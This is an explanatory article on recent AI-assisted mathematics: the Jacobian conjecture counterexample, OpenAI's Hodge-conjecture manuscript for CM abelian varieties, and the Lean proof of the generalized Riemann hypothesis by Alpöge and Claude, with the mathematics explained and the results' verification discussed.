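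Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, describes how unlikely the formula looks. The first coordinate has degree seven, so the determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them have to vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Verifying the determinant shows that the cancellation happens but not why. Tao set out to remove as many of these apparent miracles as possible.

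The explanation starts with multiplying polynomials in one variable. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) factors in three ways into a linear polynomial and a quadratic, because any of the three roots can go to the linear factor. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic, so the operation is not globally invertible.

But it is locally invertible, provided the two factors have no root in common. For example, if we know that the linear factor is close to t − 1 and the quadratic is close to (t − 2)(t − 3), we can recover both from their product by finding its three roots and assigning the one near 1 to the linear factor. The three possible choices of root for the linear factor correspond to the floors of the staircase.

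To turn this into a map on three-dimensional space, write the linear polynomial as at + b and the quadratic as ct² + dt + e. Their product is

act³ + (ad + bc)t² + (ae + bd)t + be.

The input has five numbers and the output has four, but we need three of each. Doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic leaves the product unchanged, so Tao removes this freedom by requiring that a²e − abd + b²c = 1. The expression on the left, the resultant, is zero exactly when the two factors share a root, so setting it equal to 1 also rules out shared roots and guarantees local invertibility. A second requirement, ad + bc = 1, fixes the t² coefficient of the product. The cubic now has three free coefficients, and the two equations leave a three-dimensional set of inputs.

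Surprisingly, that set is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. It could easily have been a complicated curved shape, and then the construction would have had no bearing on the conjecture. If a is not zero, we can solve the two equations for d and e, whatever b and c are. If a is zero, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b = c = 1 and leave d and e free. Tao then fits the two cases together by setting a = x and b = 1 + xy, with similar formulas for c, d and e that involve x, y and z but no division.

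Substituting these formulas into the product gives Alpöge's map. Its first coordinate is be, its second is 2(ae + bd), and its third is 2ac. The map therefore multiplies two polynomials and gives the coefficients of the result. The factor 1 + xy, which appears throughout the original formula for no obvious reason, is the constant term of the linear polynomial.

The three points from the worked check now make sense. The output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for a cubic with t³ coefficient 0, t² coefficient 1, t coefficient 0 and constant term −1/4, which is t² − 1/4. This equals (t − 1/2)(t + 1/2), and because the t³ coefficient is zero, mathematicians count a third root "at infinity". The three points are the three ways of splitting it:

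| Point (x, y, z) | Linear factor | Quadratic factor |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | t² − 1/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | t − 1/2 | t + 1/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −t − 1/2 | −t + 1/2 |

("Quadratic" here includes polynomials whose t² coefficient is zero.) Before Tao's explanation, the fractions 3/2 and 13/2 were numbers that happened to work. With it, one can predict that there are three such points and find another three by starting from a different cubic.

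Understanding comes in degrees, as surveyability does. Tao still has no completely satisfying geometric reason why the set of inputs turns out to be ordinary space. He verifies by calculation that this happens for one kind of choice of the second requirement and fails for the other two.

Other mathematicians found other explanations. On 23 July, David Speyer gave a geometric explanation in which the counterexample sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. One can draw two tangents to a circle from a point outside it, so it is unsurprising that such a sweep reaches the same place more than once. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) generalizes this mechanism and produces maps that send as many points as one likes to a typical target.

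Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know whether a person could have found the map without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) starts from the fact that the map's third coordinate factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). This alone rules out a polynomial inverse, because substituting the inverse would turn the third coordinate into a single variable, which cannot be a product of two non-constant polynomials. So van den Essen looked for a map whose third coordinate is x + x²y + x³z, which also factors, and whose other two coordinates contain z only to the first power. He made the simplest choice at every stage and arrived at the equation 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0 for the last unknown number. Its only solution is −2/3, which gives Alpöge's map with the coordinates rescaled.

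The steps need little beyond calculus and patience, but van den Essen already knew that a counterexample existed and that its third coordinate factored. He admits that extending the simpler polynomial x + x²y to a counterexample at first seemed too much to hope for, although this too turned out to be possible. His account shows that elementary methods could have found the map. It probably also shows why nobody had found it, since each simple choice looks sensible only to someone who believes a counterexample exists.

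### What made these results digestible

Both results were counterexamples, which made them easier to follow because a reader has to understand one construction instead of an argument covering every possible case. But being a counterexample does not by itself make a result easy to follow. The sets of points that refute Erdős's conjecture are much too large to draw, and a counterexample to some other conjecture could consist of a million unexplained numbers. A computer might confirm such a counterexample in a second, but nobody would understand why it works.

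Gowers measures the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, his first two hints would be to look for a counterexample and to generalize Erdős's grid. At Sawin's suggestion, he adds a third, which is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime factors small. Gowers suspects that the full list would be fairly short, because the rest is largely in the literature. The Jacobian counterexample seems to have a short list too, beginning with "multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic". A proof with a short list may be hard to discover, but once it has been found, people can keep its plan in mind.

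They can then change it, which is good evidence that they understand it, as with the rectangle of dots that also works for threes. Sawin could raise the exponent because he knew which steps of the argument were wasteful. Soon after Alpöge's post, Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, told a reporter that mathematicians could unpack and build on the unit distance result, and contrasted it with the new result. By the end of July the contrast was much weaker. A developer, Alexis Gallagher, had used GPT-5.6 to turn the single map into an infinite family, Speyer had analysed the family's geometry, and Gao had a first version of the generalization to higher dimensions.

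Both results also reached people who were able and willing to work on them at once. OpenAI sent its proof to number theorists before announcing it, and Alpöge's map was short enough for millions of people to see it in full on X. Length matters because experts have limited time. Victor Wang, who wrote the companion paper with eight others, notes that the unit distance proof fits into a few pages for someone with a semester or two of graduate number theory, so checking it went fairly smoothly. He thinks the experts might have been less willing to go through the details if it had been even a bit longer.

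## OpenAI's October release and the special case of the Hodge conjecture

Unlike the unit distance proof, the Hodge proof that Kim discussed came out alongside hundreds of others. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts in a public online repository. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they fall into 372 families of results and came from a model OpenAI had not released. A month earlier, the same model had produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, the subject of another Millennium Prize Problem.

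OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the same figure, and both articles attribute it to the company. Many of the 372 results are only partial. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims that 63% of them are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems the model tried. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so readers of most of them had no counterexample to check, unlike readers of the unit distance and Jacobian results.

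On average, each result took about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro uses for thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But the Hodge proof was one of two results that OpenAI produced outside its standard procedure. The other was a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues infer from this that the zeta result needed far more than three hours, and the same may be true of the Hodge proof.

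OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, although AGMAI, the independent group of mathematicians advising it, had asked AI companies to publish the prompts behind every result. Leech and colleagues object to calling the summaries "reasoning traces" because they are compressed accounts of what the model tried. For the unit distance problem, Shankar could at least learn from the model's notes which answer it had mostly favored, but readers of most of the October manuscripts have only the finished argument.

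### Which results had a Lean proof

Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Verge, says that OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. The total is presumably 719 instead of 722 because OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts. Many families contain several manuscripts, so the percentage of problems with a formalized result may be different.

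The share may have been somewhat higher for the most famous problems. Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University used AI to go through 38 prominent families and extract their new ideas. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) lists 19 of the 38 as having a Lean proof of the main result, and the Hodge result is not among those 19.

OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof might have problems, and promised to fix them quickly. The first problems appeared within two days. By 8 October the company had removed three papers because of a sign error, such as writing a plus instead of a minus, and had revised more than a dozen others. Leech and colleagues counted 14 repairs by 10 October and considered this normal for research at the frontier. That seems fair, given how many errors were found in the published proof of the classification of finite simple groups. But a human author, perhaps with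 a referee's help, would usually have found some of the mistakes before publication.

A withdrawn paper can also undermine papers that rely on it. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, for example, depends on two other new manuscripts that had not been independently checked. Xie notes that the Hodge proof, by contrast, does not cite a withdrawn paper on "eightfolds" (shapes with eight complex dimensions), and that the other papers in its family use its result but supply no part of its proof. Mistakes elsewhere in the family should therefore not affect it, though a mistake in it could affect several of the others.

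### What the Hodge conjecture says

Before the release, on 11 September, *OpenAI杀疯了！五天内再破千禧年数学难题，霍奇猜想也要被攻破了？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that OpenAI had made substantial progress on a second Millennium Prize Problem, said to be the Hodge conjecture. Cao's *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture* repeats the opposite rumour, that OpenAI might have a counterexample. The release solved no Millennium Prize Problem, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

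The conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations, called algebraic varieties. The equation x² + y² = 1 defines a circle, for example. Geometers usually let the unknowns be complex numbers, such as 2 + 3i, and add points at infinity so that the shape has no gaps. The equation y² = x³ − x then defines a torus, the surface of a doughnut. This surface has one complex dimension, which amounts to two ordinary dimensions because a complex number has two parts.

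Topology studies the features of a shape that survive bending and stretching. A torus has two basic loops that cannot be shrunk to a point, one around the hole and one around the tube. Shapes with more dimensions can also contain closed surfaces, and their higher-dimensional counterparts, that cannot be shrunk to a point. Mathematicians assign a class to each such feature. Two surfaces have the same class if we can deform one into the other, and we can add classes or multiply them by fractions.

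Let E be the torus above. The pairs (P, Q) of points on E form a new shape, E × E, with two complex dimensions. Moving P around the two basic loops of E gives two loops, a and b, and moving Q gives two more, a′ and b′. Any two of the four loops together sweep out a surface, so E × E has six basic classes of surface.

Some surfaces in E × E, called subvarieties, are defined by equations. Fixing Q and letting P vary gives a copy of E, with class ab. Fixing P instead gives another copy, with class a′b′, and the condition P = Q gives a third. But no equations define the surface aa′, on which P moves along one loop while Q moves along another.

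We can tell these cases apart with a test. A subvariety contains i times every direction it contains, because i behaves like any other number in its equations. So its class stays the same when we turn all the complex directions through the same angle. On E × E, a quarter turn takes a to b and a′ to b′, so aa′ becomes bb′ and fails the test. The same turn takes b to −a and b′ to −a′, so bb′ becomes aa′. The sum aa′ + bb′ therefore stays the same, as it does for every other angle. A Hodge class is a combination of the basic classes, with fractions as coefficients, that passes this test.

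Every subvariety gives a Hodge class. According to the Hodge conjecture, every Hodge class also comes from subvarieties, if we allow combinations with fractional coefficients. Popular accounts tend to leave out the test. For example, 凤凰网 wrote that every such topological hole has a rigid skeleton of algebraic equations, which is false for aa′.

The class aa′ + bb′ does come from subvarieties, as the conjecture predicts, because E has an unusual symmetry. If (x, y) satisfies y² = x³ − x, then so does (−x, iy), since both sides of the equation change sign. The pairs in which Q is the image of P under this symmetry form a fourth subvariety. Adding the classes ab and a′b′ and subtracting the class of this fourth subvariety gives aa′ + bb′. Most tori have no such symmetry, and they also lack the extra Hodge class.

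This is an instance of the easiest known case. Solomon Lefschetz proved in the 1920s, before William Hodge stated the conjecture, that Hodge classes come from subvarieties when the subvarieties have one complex dimension fewer than the whole shape. Together with the hard Lefschetz theorem, his result also settles the conjecture for subvarieties with one complex dimension. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for the dimensions in between.

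### Hodge classes with no visible subvariety

Abelian varieties are the higher-dimensional counterparts of E. They are tori, of any complex dimension, that can be defined by polynomial equations, and one with g complex dimensions has 2g basic loops. CM stands for complex multiplication, and the symmetry of E is the simplest example. *Transcending Algebraic Geometry* (2026) defines a CM abelian variety as one whose Hodge structure splits into pieces of rank 1 once we allow more general numbers as coefficients. For E, these pieces are the combinations a − ib and a + ib. A quarter turn multiplies the first by i and the second by −i, so each stays on its own line.

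CM abelian varieties are special, but some lie as close as we like to any given abelian variety, much as fractions do to any real number. However, a theorem about CM varieties does not simply carry over to nearby varieties, because a CM variety usually has Hodge classes that those around it lack.

Lefschetz's theorem is not enough to settle the conjecture for abelian varieties, though for some time it seemed that it might be. Two subvarieties usually meet in a smaller one, so the theorem would be enough if every Hodge class were a combination of such intersections. In the 1960s David Mumford found a CM abelian variety with four complex dimensions for which this fails. According to Cao, John Tate told André Weil about it in 1965, and Weil soon saw that it belonged to a family of examples. Weil needed only a symmetry that divides the complex directions evenly into two groups. The even split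 guarantees that certain classes pass the test, but it does not help to find a subvariety.

On E × E the symmetry had produced both the Hodge class and the subvariety. Weil saw no reason for this to happen in general, and suspected that the conjecture was false. He wrote to Tate that "it is now up to you to exhibit algebraic cycles" (combinations of subvarieties) for these classes, while he would try to show that there were none.

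Weil's classes turned out to be the main obstacle in low dimensions. In *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds*, Broe and Jiang (2026) explain that Tankeev, Moonen and Zarhin had reduced the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties of up to five complex dimensions to Weil's classes in dimension four, and that Markman then found the subvarieties for those classes. In September 2026, *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds and the Hodge conjecture* (2026) extended this result to products of any number of copies of a four-dimensional CM variety.

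In higher dimensions the CM case was still open, but Hazama had shown that to settle it for every CM abelian variety, it was enough to treat subvarieties with two complex dimensions fewer than the whole shape. *A holomorphic (2,2)-Theorem for Abelian varieties of CM-type* (2026), also from September, shows that the corresponding Hodge classes all come from certain objects in complex analysis. The remaining step was to get from those objects to subvarieties.

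### What the manuscript proves and how

The October manuscript, if correct, settles all of these cases at once. Its theorem is that every Hodge class on a CM abelian variety of any dimension comes from subvarieties of the appropriate size. The word "rational" in "rational Hodge conjecture" refers to the fractional coefficients. Most of the Millennium Prize Problem is still open, because the theorem covers only abelian varieties with CM, and abelian varieties are only one kind of algebraic variety.

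Xie gives the length as about 3,900 lines of TeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use, but gives no page count. Xie describes the argument as having three main parts.

The first part is a kind of bookkeeping that we can follow with the turning test. On a CM abelian variety, the rank-1 pieces come in mirror-image pairs. Turning all the complex directions forwards turns one piece of each pair forwards and the other backwards, so we need to record only one piece from each pair, with a plus sign for forwards and a minus sign for backwards. A CM variety with three complex dimensions therefore gives a row of three signs.

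If four such varieties, A, B, C and D, have the same kind of symmetries, we can multiply one piece from each. The product passes the test if two pieces turn forwards and two turn backwards, because the turns then cancel. Since a Hodge class must have fractions as coefficients, the turns must cancel in every column. The table shows an example before and after a change to the first two rows.

| Variety | Signs before | Signs after |
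|---|---|---|
| A | + + − | + + + |
| B | + − + | + − − |
| C | − − − | − − − |
| D | − + + | − + + |

Every column on the left has two pluses and two minuses, so there is a Hodge class. But no two rows are opposites, so Lefschetz's theorem doesn't provide the subvariety. If A and B exchange their third signs, A becomes the opposite of C and B the opposite of D. A pair of opposite rows gives a Hodge class that Lefschetz's theorem covers, so the remaining class is a product of two known ones.

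To justify the exchange, the proof has to find a subvariety that links A and B to A′ and B′, the two other varieties that the new rows belong to. Xie calls the exchange a "two-row swap". He explains that the manuscript reduces every Hodge class on a CM abelian variety to a relation of this form, in which the signs of two varieties add up to the same totals as the signs of two others. This part builds on work by Hazama and others.

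The second part constructs the link using a ball quotient, a type of surface with two complex dimensions, which maps to all four varieties. An integral over the surface determines whether the surface contributes to the Hodge class we want. If the integral is zero, the surface does not contribute. Such integrals are often very hard to calculate directly.

The manuscript avoids most of this difficulty with what Xie calls "fixed-input variation". It starts from a setting in which the integral is not zero, fixes nearly all the data and varies the rest continuously. The integral then changes continuously and cannot jump to zero, so it is also non-zero for nearby settings. Only settings with rational coordinates correspond to the required varieties, but there are rational points arbitrarily close to any point. The proof can therefore use one where the signs are right and the integral is still not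 zero. Xie's literature search found no earlier use of this step, although the overall verdict was that the proof combines known methods.

The third part shows that the surfaces map to the prescribed CM varieties. It uses Hecke operators, which are averaging operations from number theory. The number of times a prime q divides certain numbers associated with these operators shows whether a piece turns forwards or backwards. This method avoids a large classification theorem by Jonathan Rogawski that might otherwise be needed.

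Xie advises specialists to check especially carefully both the claim that the integral varies continuously and the sign conventions, which have to agree across several formulas from different parts of mathematics. The signs deserve some attention because the whole argument depends on telling pluses from minuses, and OpenAI had already lost three manuscripts to a sign error. But Xie's survey explains the proof without verifying it, and neither warning is evidence of a mistake.

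### How it could help a number theorist

Number theorists often replace complex numbers with remainders on division by a prime. Modulo 5, for example, the number 2 can serve as i, because 2² = 4 and 4 leaves the same remainder as −1. The point (2, 1) satisfies y² = x³ − x modulo 5, since 2³ − 2 = 6 and 1² = 1 both leave remainder 1. The symmetry (x, y) → (−x, 2y) sends it to (−2, 2), or equivalently (3, 2), which also satisfies the equation because 3³ − 3 = 24 and 2² = 4 both leave remainder 4.

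So the symmetry of E and the subvariety of E × E that it defines both survive the change to remainders, but the loops a and b are lost, because modulo 5 there are only finitely many points and nothing for a loop to go around. A Hodge class that we know only from the turning test is therefore awkward to use in arithmetic. Once we know that it comes from subvarieties, we can take their equations and work with remainders.

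Before October, number theorists who needed this for CM abelian varieties generally either assumed the conjecture or worked with a substitute. The best-known substitute comes from Pierre Deligne, who proved that Hodge classes on abelian varieties are "absolute". Roughly, this means they remain Hodge classes if we change how the coefficients of the equations sit inside the complex numbers. According to Cao, Deligne found this after Benedict Gross, who was then looking for a thesis topic, explained a related result to him. Absolute Hodge classes behave like subvarieties in many arguments, but they have no equations to reduce modulo a prime.

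*Periods and CM motives of abelian type* (2026) illustrates the resulting conditions. It compares ways of classifying certain building blocks of geometry that come from CM abelian varieties. Some of the comparisons hold unconditionally, but others hold fully only under an extra hypothesis, such as the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties. As stated, that hypothesis covers all abelian varieties, so the October result does not remove it, but an expert might now want to check whether the CM case is enough.

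Kim may have dropped an assumption like this, or a long argument that avoided one. The reports of Kim's remarks mention complicated technical details but do not specify them.

The most important known consequence concerns the Tate conjecture, the arithmetic counterpart of the Hodge conjecture. It also predicts that certain classes come from subvarieties, but it identifies those classes using symmetries of the number system instead of turns of the complex directions. James Milne showed in 1999 that the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties implies the Tate conjecture for all abelian varieties over finite fields, which are finite number systems such as the remainders modulo 5. The result covers all of them, even though CM varieties are special among complex ones, because every abelian variety over a finite field is closely related to the reduction of a CM variety. Milne still had to do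 more than reduce equations, because an abelian variety over a finite field can have more subvarieties than the complex one it comes from.

So the special case matters much more in number theory than its place in the full conjecture suggests. According to Xie, Milne's work also shows that the special case implies the Hodge standard conjecture for abelian varieties, a related statement about how subvarieties intersect. The proofs of all these consequences depend on the October manuscript being correct.

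### Who has read the proof

The first public reactions were mostly to the release as a whole. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which collected responses on 8 and 9 October, the mathematician Henry Wilton wrote that the write-ups seemed to vary wildly in quality and that he expected checking and digesting the ones he cared about to take months. He was referring to problems about groups, but the Hodge proof draws on at least as many specialities. Readers need to be comfortable with complex geometry, theta series (infinite sums with unusually strong symmetries) and the arithmetic of abelian varieties, and few people know all three well.

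Xie's account, which covers the manuscripts as of 11 October, is the most detailed description of the method so far. In November Broe and Jiang, who had each previously worked on the Tate conjecture for abelian varieties, wrote that the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties "was proved", and with it the Tate conjecture over finite fields. They are presumably referring to OpenAI's manuscript. Their own main theorem uses Markman's results, so it does not depend on the OpenAI proof.

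This is encouraging, because specialists in such a closely related field would probably hesitate to call a result proved if they had serious doubts about it. But mathematicians often call a recent result proved because of its reputation or after reading only part of the proof, and the sentence appears in a survey of earlier work. The sentence is also compatible with Kim's uncertainty, later that month, about whether anyone fully understood the proof. The nine-author companion paper gave the unit distance result much stronger support.

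As far as is publicly known, nobody had produced a comparable paper on the Hodge proof or formalized the proof in Lean by early December 2026. Formalizing it could be a large job, because the theorems it takes from the literature would also have to be in Lean, including Milne's results and deep comparisons between complex geometry and arithmetic modulo a prime. Axiom's agents formalized a much longer proof, but it was in group theory, which requires far less background.

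## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. Mathematicians received its proof in Lean, without a paper, whereas OpenAI's Hodge proof came only as a paper. The Riemann proof also came much earlier than most people expected. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

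### The zeta function and its zeros

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as a sum. We choose a number s greater than 1, raise every whole number to the power s, and add up the reciprocals:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For s = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that a product with one factor for each prime gives the same value:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × …

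*The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains why. The factor for 2 equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ + …, and the factor for 3 equals 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …. Multiplying them gives one term for every number built from 2s and 3s, such as 12 = 4 × 3. With a factor for every prime, each whole number appears exactly once, because it breaks down into primes in only one way. The zeta function therefore carries information about the primes, although the original sum has the same kind of term for every whole number.

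Riemann allowed s to be a complex number. The sum has no total when the real part of s is 1 or less. Subtracting every even-numbered term twice from it gives 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + …, which equals (1 − 2/2ˢ) × ζ(s) and has a total whenever the real part of s is positive. Dividing this new sum by 1 − 2/2ˢ therefore gives ζ(s) in a larger region. A symmetry between s and 1 − s then extends the function to every complex number except 1.

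A zero is a value of s for which ζ(s) = 0. The negative even numbers are zeros, and mathematicians call them trivial because they follow directly from the symmetry. All the other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1. The first is at about 1/2 + 14.13i. The Riemann hypothesis is that every non-trivial zero has real part exactly 1/2.

### From zeros to primes

Primes gradually become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Adding up these densities gives an estimate, written li(x), of how many primes there are up to x. The Clay Mathematics Institute explains that the primes follow this estimate on average, and that the Riemann hypothesis is about how far they deviate from it.

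In Riemann's formula for the number of primes, each non-trivial zero adds a wave to the estimate. If the zero has real part β and imaginary part t, the height of the wave grows roughly like xᵝ/t. The symmetry pairs any zero with real part 0.4 with another whose real part is 0.6, so the error is smallest when all the real parts are 1/2. Assuming that they are, Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the number of primes up to x differs from li(x) by less than

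(√x × ln x) / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. There are 78,498 primes up to a million. The estimate is 78,628, which is 130 too many, and Schoenfeld's limit is about 550. Up to a trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes. The estimate is out by 38,263, and the limit is about 1.1 million.

Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that computers had already confirmed the hypothesis for the first 12 trillion zeros. Almost nobody thought it was false, but no amount of checking could have proved it. Those zeros have imaginary parts up to about 3 trillion. If a zero just beyond them had real part 0.9, the hypothesis would be false. But because we divide by the imaginary part t, the wave from this zero would stay smaller than √x until x had more than 30 digits, so nobody would have noticed it by counting primes.

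### What the generalized version adds

Alpöge also proved a broader statement about Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function but have a repeating pattern of coefficients. One of the simplest is

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …,

with a plus for numbers that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 and a minus for those that leave remainder 3. Its zeros determine how evenly the primes divide between the two kinds. Up to a million, 39,175 primes leave remainder 1 and 39,322 leave remainder 3. The generalized Riemann hypothesis puts the non-trivial zeros of all these functions on the same line as those of the zeta function. The primes then divide almost equally among the possible remainders, whatever number we divide by, with an error of roughly √x.

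Mathematicians had long used both statements without a proof. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) mentions hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". For example, in 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number is prime, but could guarantee its speed only by assuming the generalized version, which has since been proved.

Other results need more than Alpöge has proved. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved a conjecture of Emil Artin by assuming the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers number fields like those in the unit distance proof. One consequence is that for infinitely many primes p, the decimal expansion of 1/p has a repeating block of p − 1 digits, the greatest possible length, as in 1/7 = 0.142857142857…. Alpöge expects to prove the extended version too, given more time. By the end of November, Axiom had extended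 the method to whole families of number fields, although its result still depends on three published theorems, according to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026).

### Four pages and 17 million lines

On Friday 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website, with links to an archive in 14 parts. The archive contains 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The interactive map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that one file contains the statements of the claim and a second contains their proofs, which cite theorems from the remaining 175,185. The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib confirmed the proof on 21 November.

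No one has read the whole proof. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that reading its code at an ordinary speed for eight hours a day, without stopping to think, would take more than 13 working years.

Alpöge gave two reasons for not publishing a readable paper. He had a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, and the only long text he could have produced quickly was what he called a "massive unreadable travesty" of AI writing. He thought it would be wrong to post that, so he released only the Lean code. He wrote that he would do his best to understand the argument, speak about it and write it up properly.

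In a footnote he added that he had produced a written version for fun and had reached more than 250,000 pages. Claude called it a "book", and its first theorem opened with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. He later called this page count a joke. In his post on X on Monday 23 November, which Landymore quotes, he explained that he had tried to make the text as long as possible because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. It isn't entirely clear whether the longer text ever existed, and neither version is public, but 60,000 is the better figure to quote. Pagel was still using 250,000 a week after the correction.

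Both figures probably reflect how Claude wrote the proof more than how much mathematics it needs. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one has about 300,000. At 50 lines to a page, these would fill about 1,500 and 6,000 pages, compared with 340,000 for the original code. Alpöge had written in the note that the argument would probably become far simpler very soon.

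Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Conrad had been the doctoral supervisor of Alessandro Masullo, who had a rival human-written proof in draft. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), and doubts that Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. On this view, Conrad's objection comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. The next few days gave Persiflage's position some support, because releasing the proof let other people start checking and explaining it at once.

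### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

In August, Anthropic described an earlier attempt by Claude that failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a new partial result about the zeros. Alpöge was one of the two mathematicians who examined that result.

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. This is much weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which puts them all at 1/2, but mathematicians had not been able to prove even the weaker statement. Human experts had unpacked the proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alpöge doesn't discuss this result by name in his note, but he credits OpenAI with good taste for including another argument, in which he recognized a basic form of a method due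 to the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. The first entry in the note's timeline concerns Stepanov's method and is dated 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release.

Alpöge had hoped since he was a student to work on the Riemann hypothesis eventually, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. By his account, he and Claude had been studying a simpler setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he chose to move to a corresponding situation for the ordinary primes. From there, he says, Claude increasingly took the lead. He says he has little expertise in automorphic forms on large groups, which are central to the proof. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warns that some entries paraphrase explanations from Claude that he cannot vouch for.

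Alpöge, who knows the proof's history best, can explain why he looked where he did, but not everything Claude found there. The proof still involved more human guidance than most of OpenAI's October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's single prompts.

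### Two older ideas behind the proof

The proof develops a trick that Pafnuty Chebyshev used in the 1850s. The number of ways to choose 10 things from 20 is 11 × 12 × … × 20 divided by 1 × 2 × … × 10, which is 184,756. Nothing in the second product can cancel the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, so they all divide 184,756, and so does their product, 46,189. A positive whole number is at least as large as any number that divides it, so the product of the primes is at most 184,756. This is less than 2²⁰, the number of ways to choose any number of things from 20, so the product of the primes is also less than 2²⁰.

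The same reasoning shows that the product of the primes between n and 2n is always less than 4ⁿ. The true product is roughly eⁿ, where e is about 2.72, so this bound is far too loose for the Riemann hypothesis, which requires the exponent to be right to within about √n.

Stepanov's method comes from a version of the hypothesis that was proved long ago. This version concerns the number of solutions to equations modulo a prime, rather than the number of primes. The equation y² = x³ − x, for example, has seven solutions modulo 5. In general, the number of solutions modulo p differs from p by at most 2√p, again a square-root error. André Weil proved the underlying result around 1940 using deep geometry. In 1969 Stepanov found an elementary proof for equations of this kind.

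Stepanov constructs a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, just as (x − 3)² has a zero at 3 that counts twice. A polynomial of degree 1,200 has at most 1,200 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated 100 times, there are at most 12 solutions. More repeats give a tighter limit but make the polynomial harder to construct. The best compromise is to repeat each zero about √p times.

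Whole numbers have a partial counterpart to this. Divisibility by 7 corresponds to a zero, and divisibility by 49 to a double zero. But we find repeated zeros of a polynomial by differentiating it, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge emphasizes this obstacle in the note.

### Chains of theta lifts

The proof gets around the obstacle by differentiating functions whose values are closely related to whole numbers. A theta function is an infinite sum such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, in which the exponents are the square numbers. Multiplying this sum by itself gives 1 + 4q + 4q² + 4q⁴ + 8q⁵ + …. The 8 in front of q⁵ is the number of knight's moves of length √5 from the unit distance problem.

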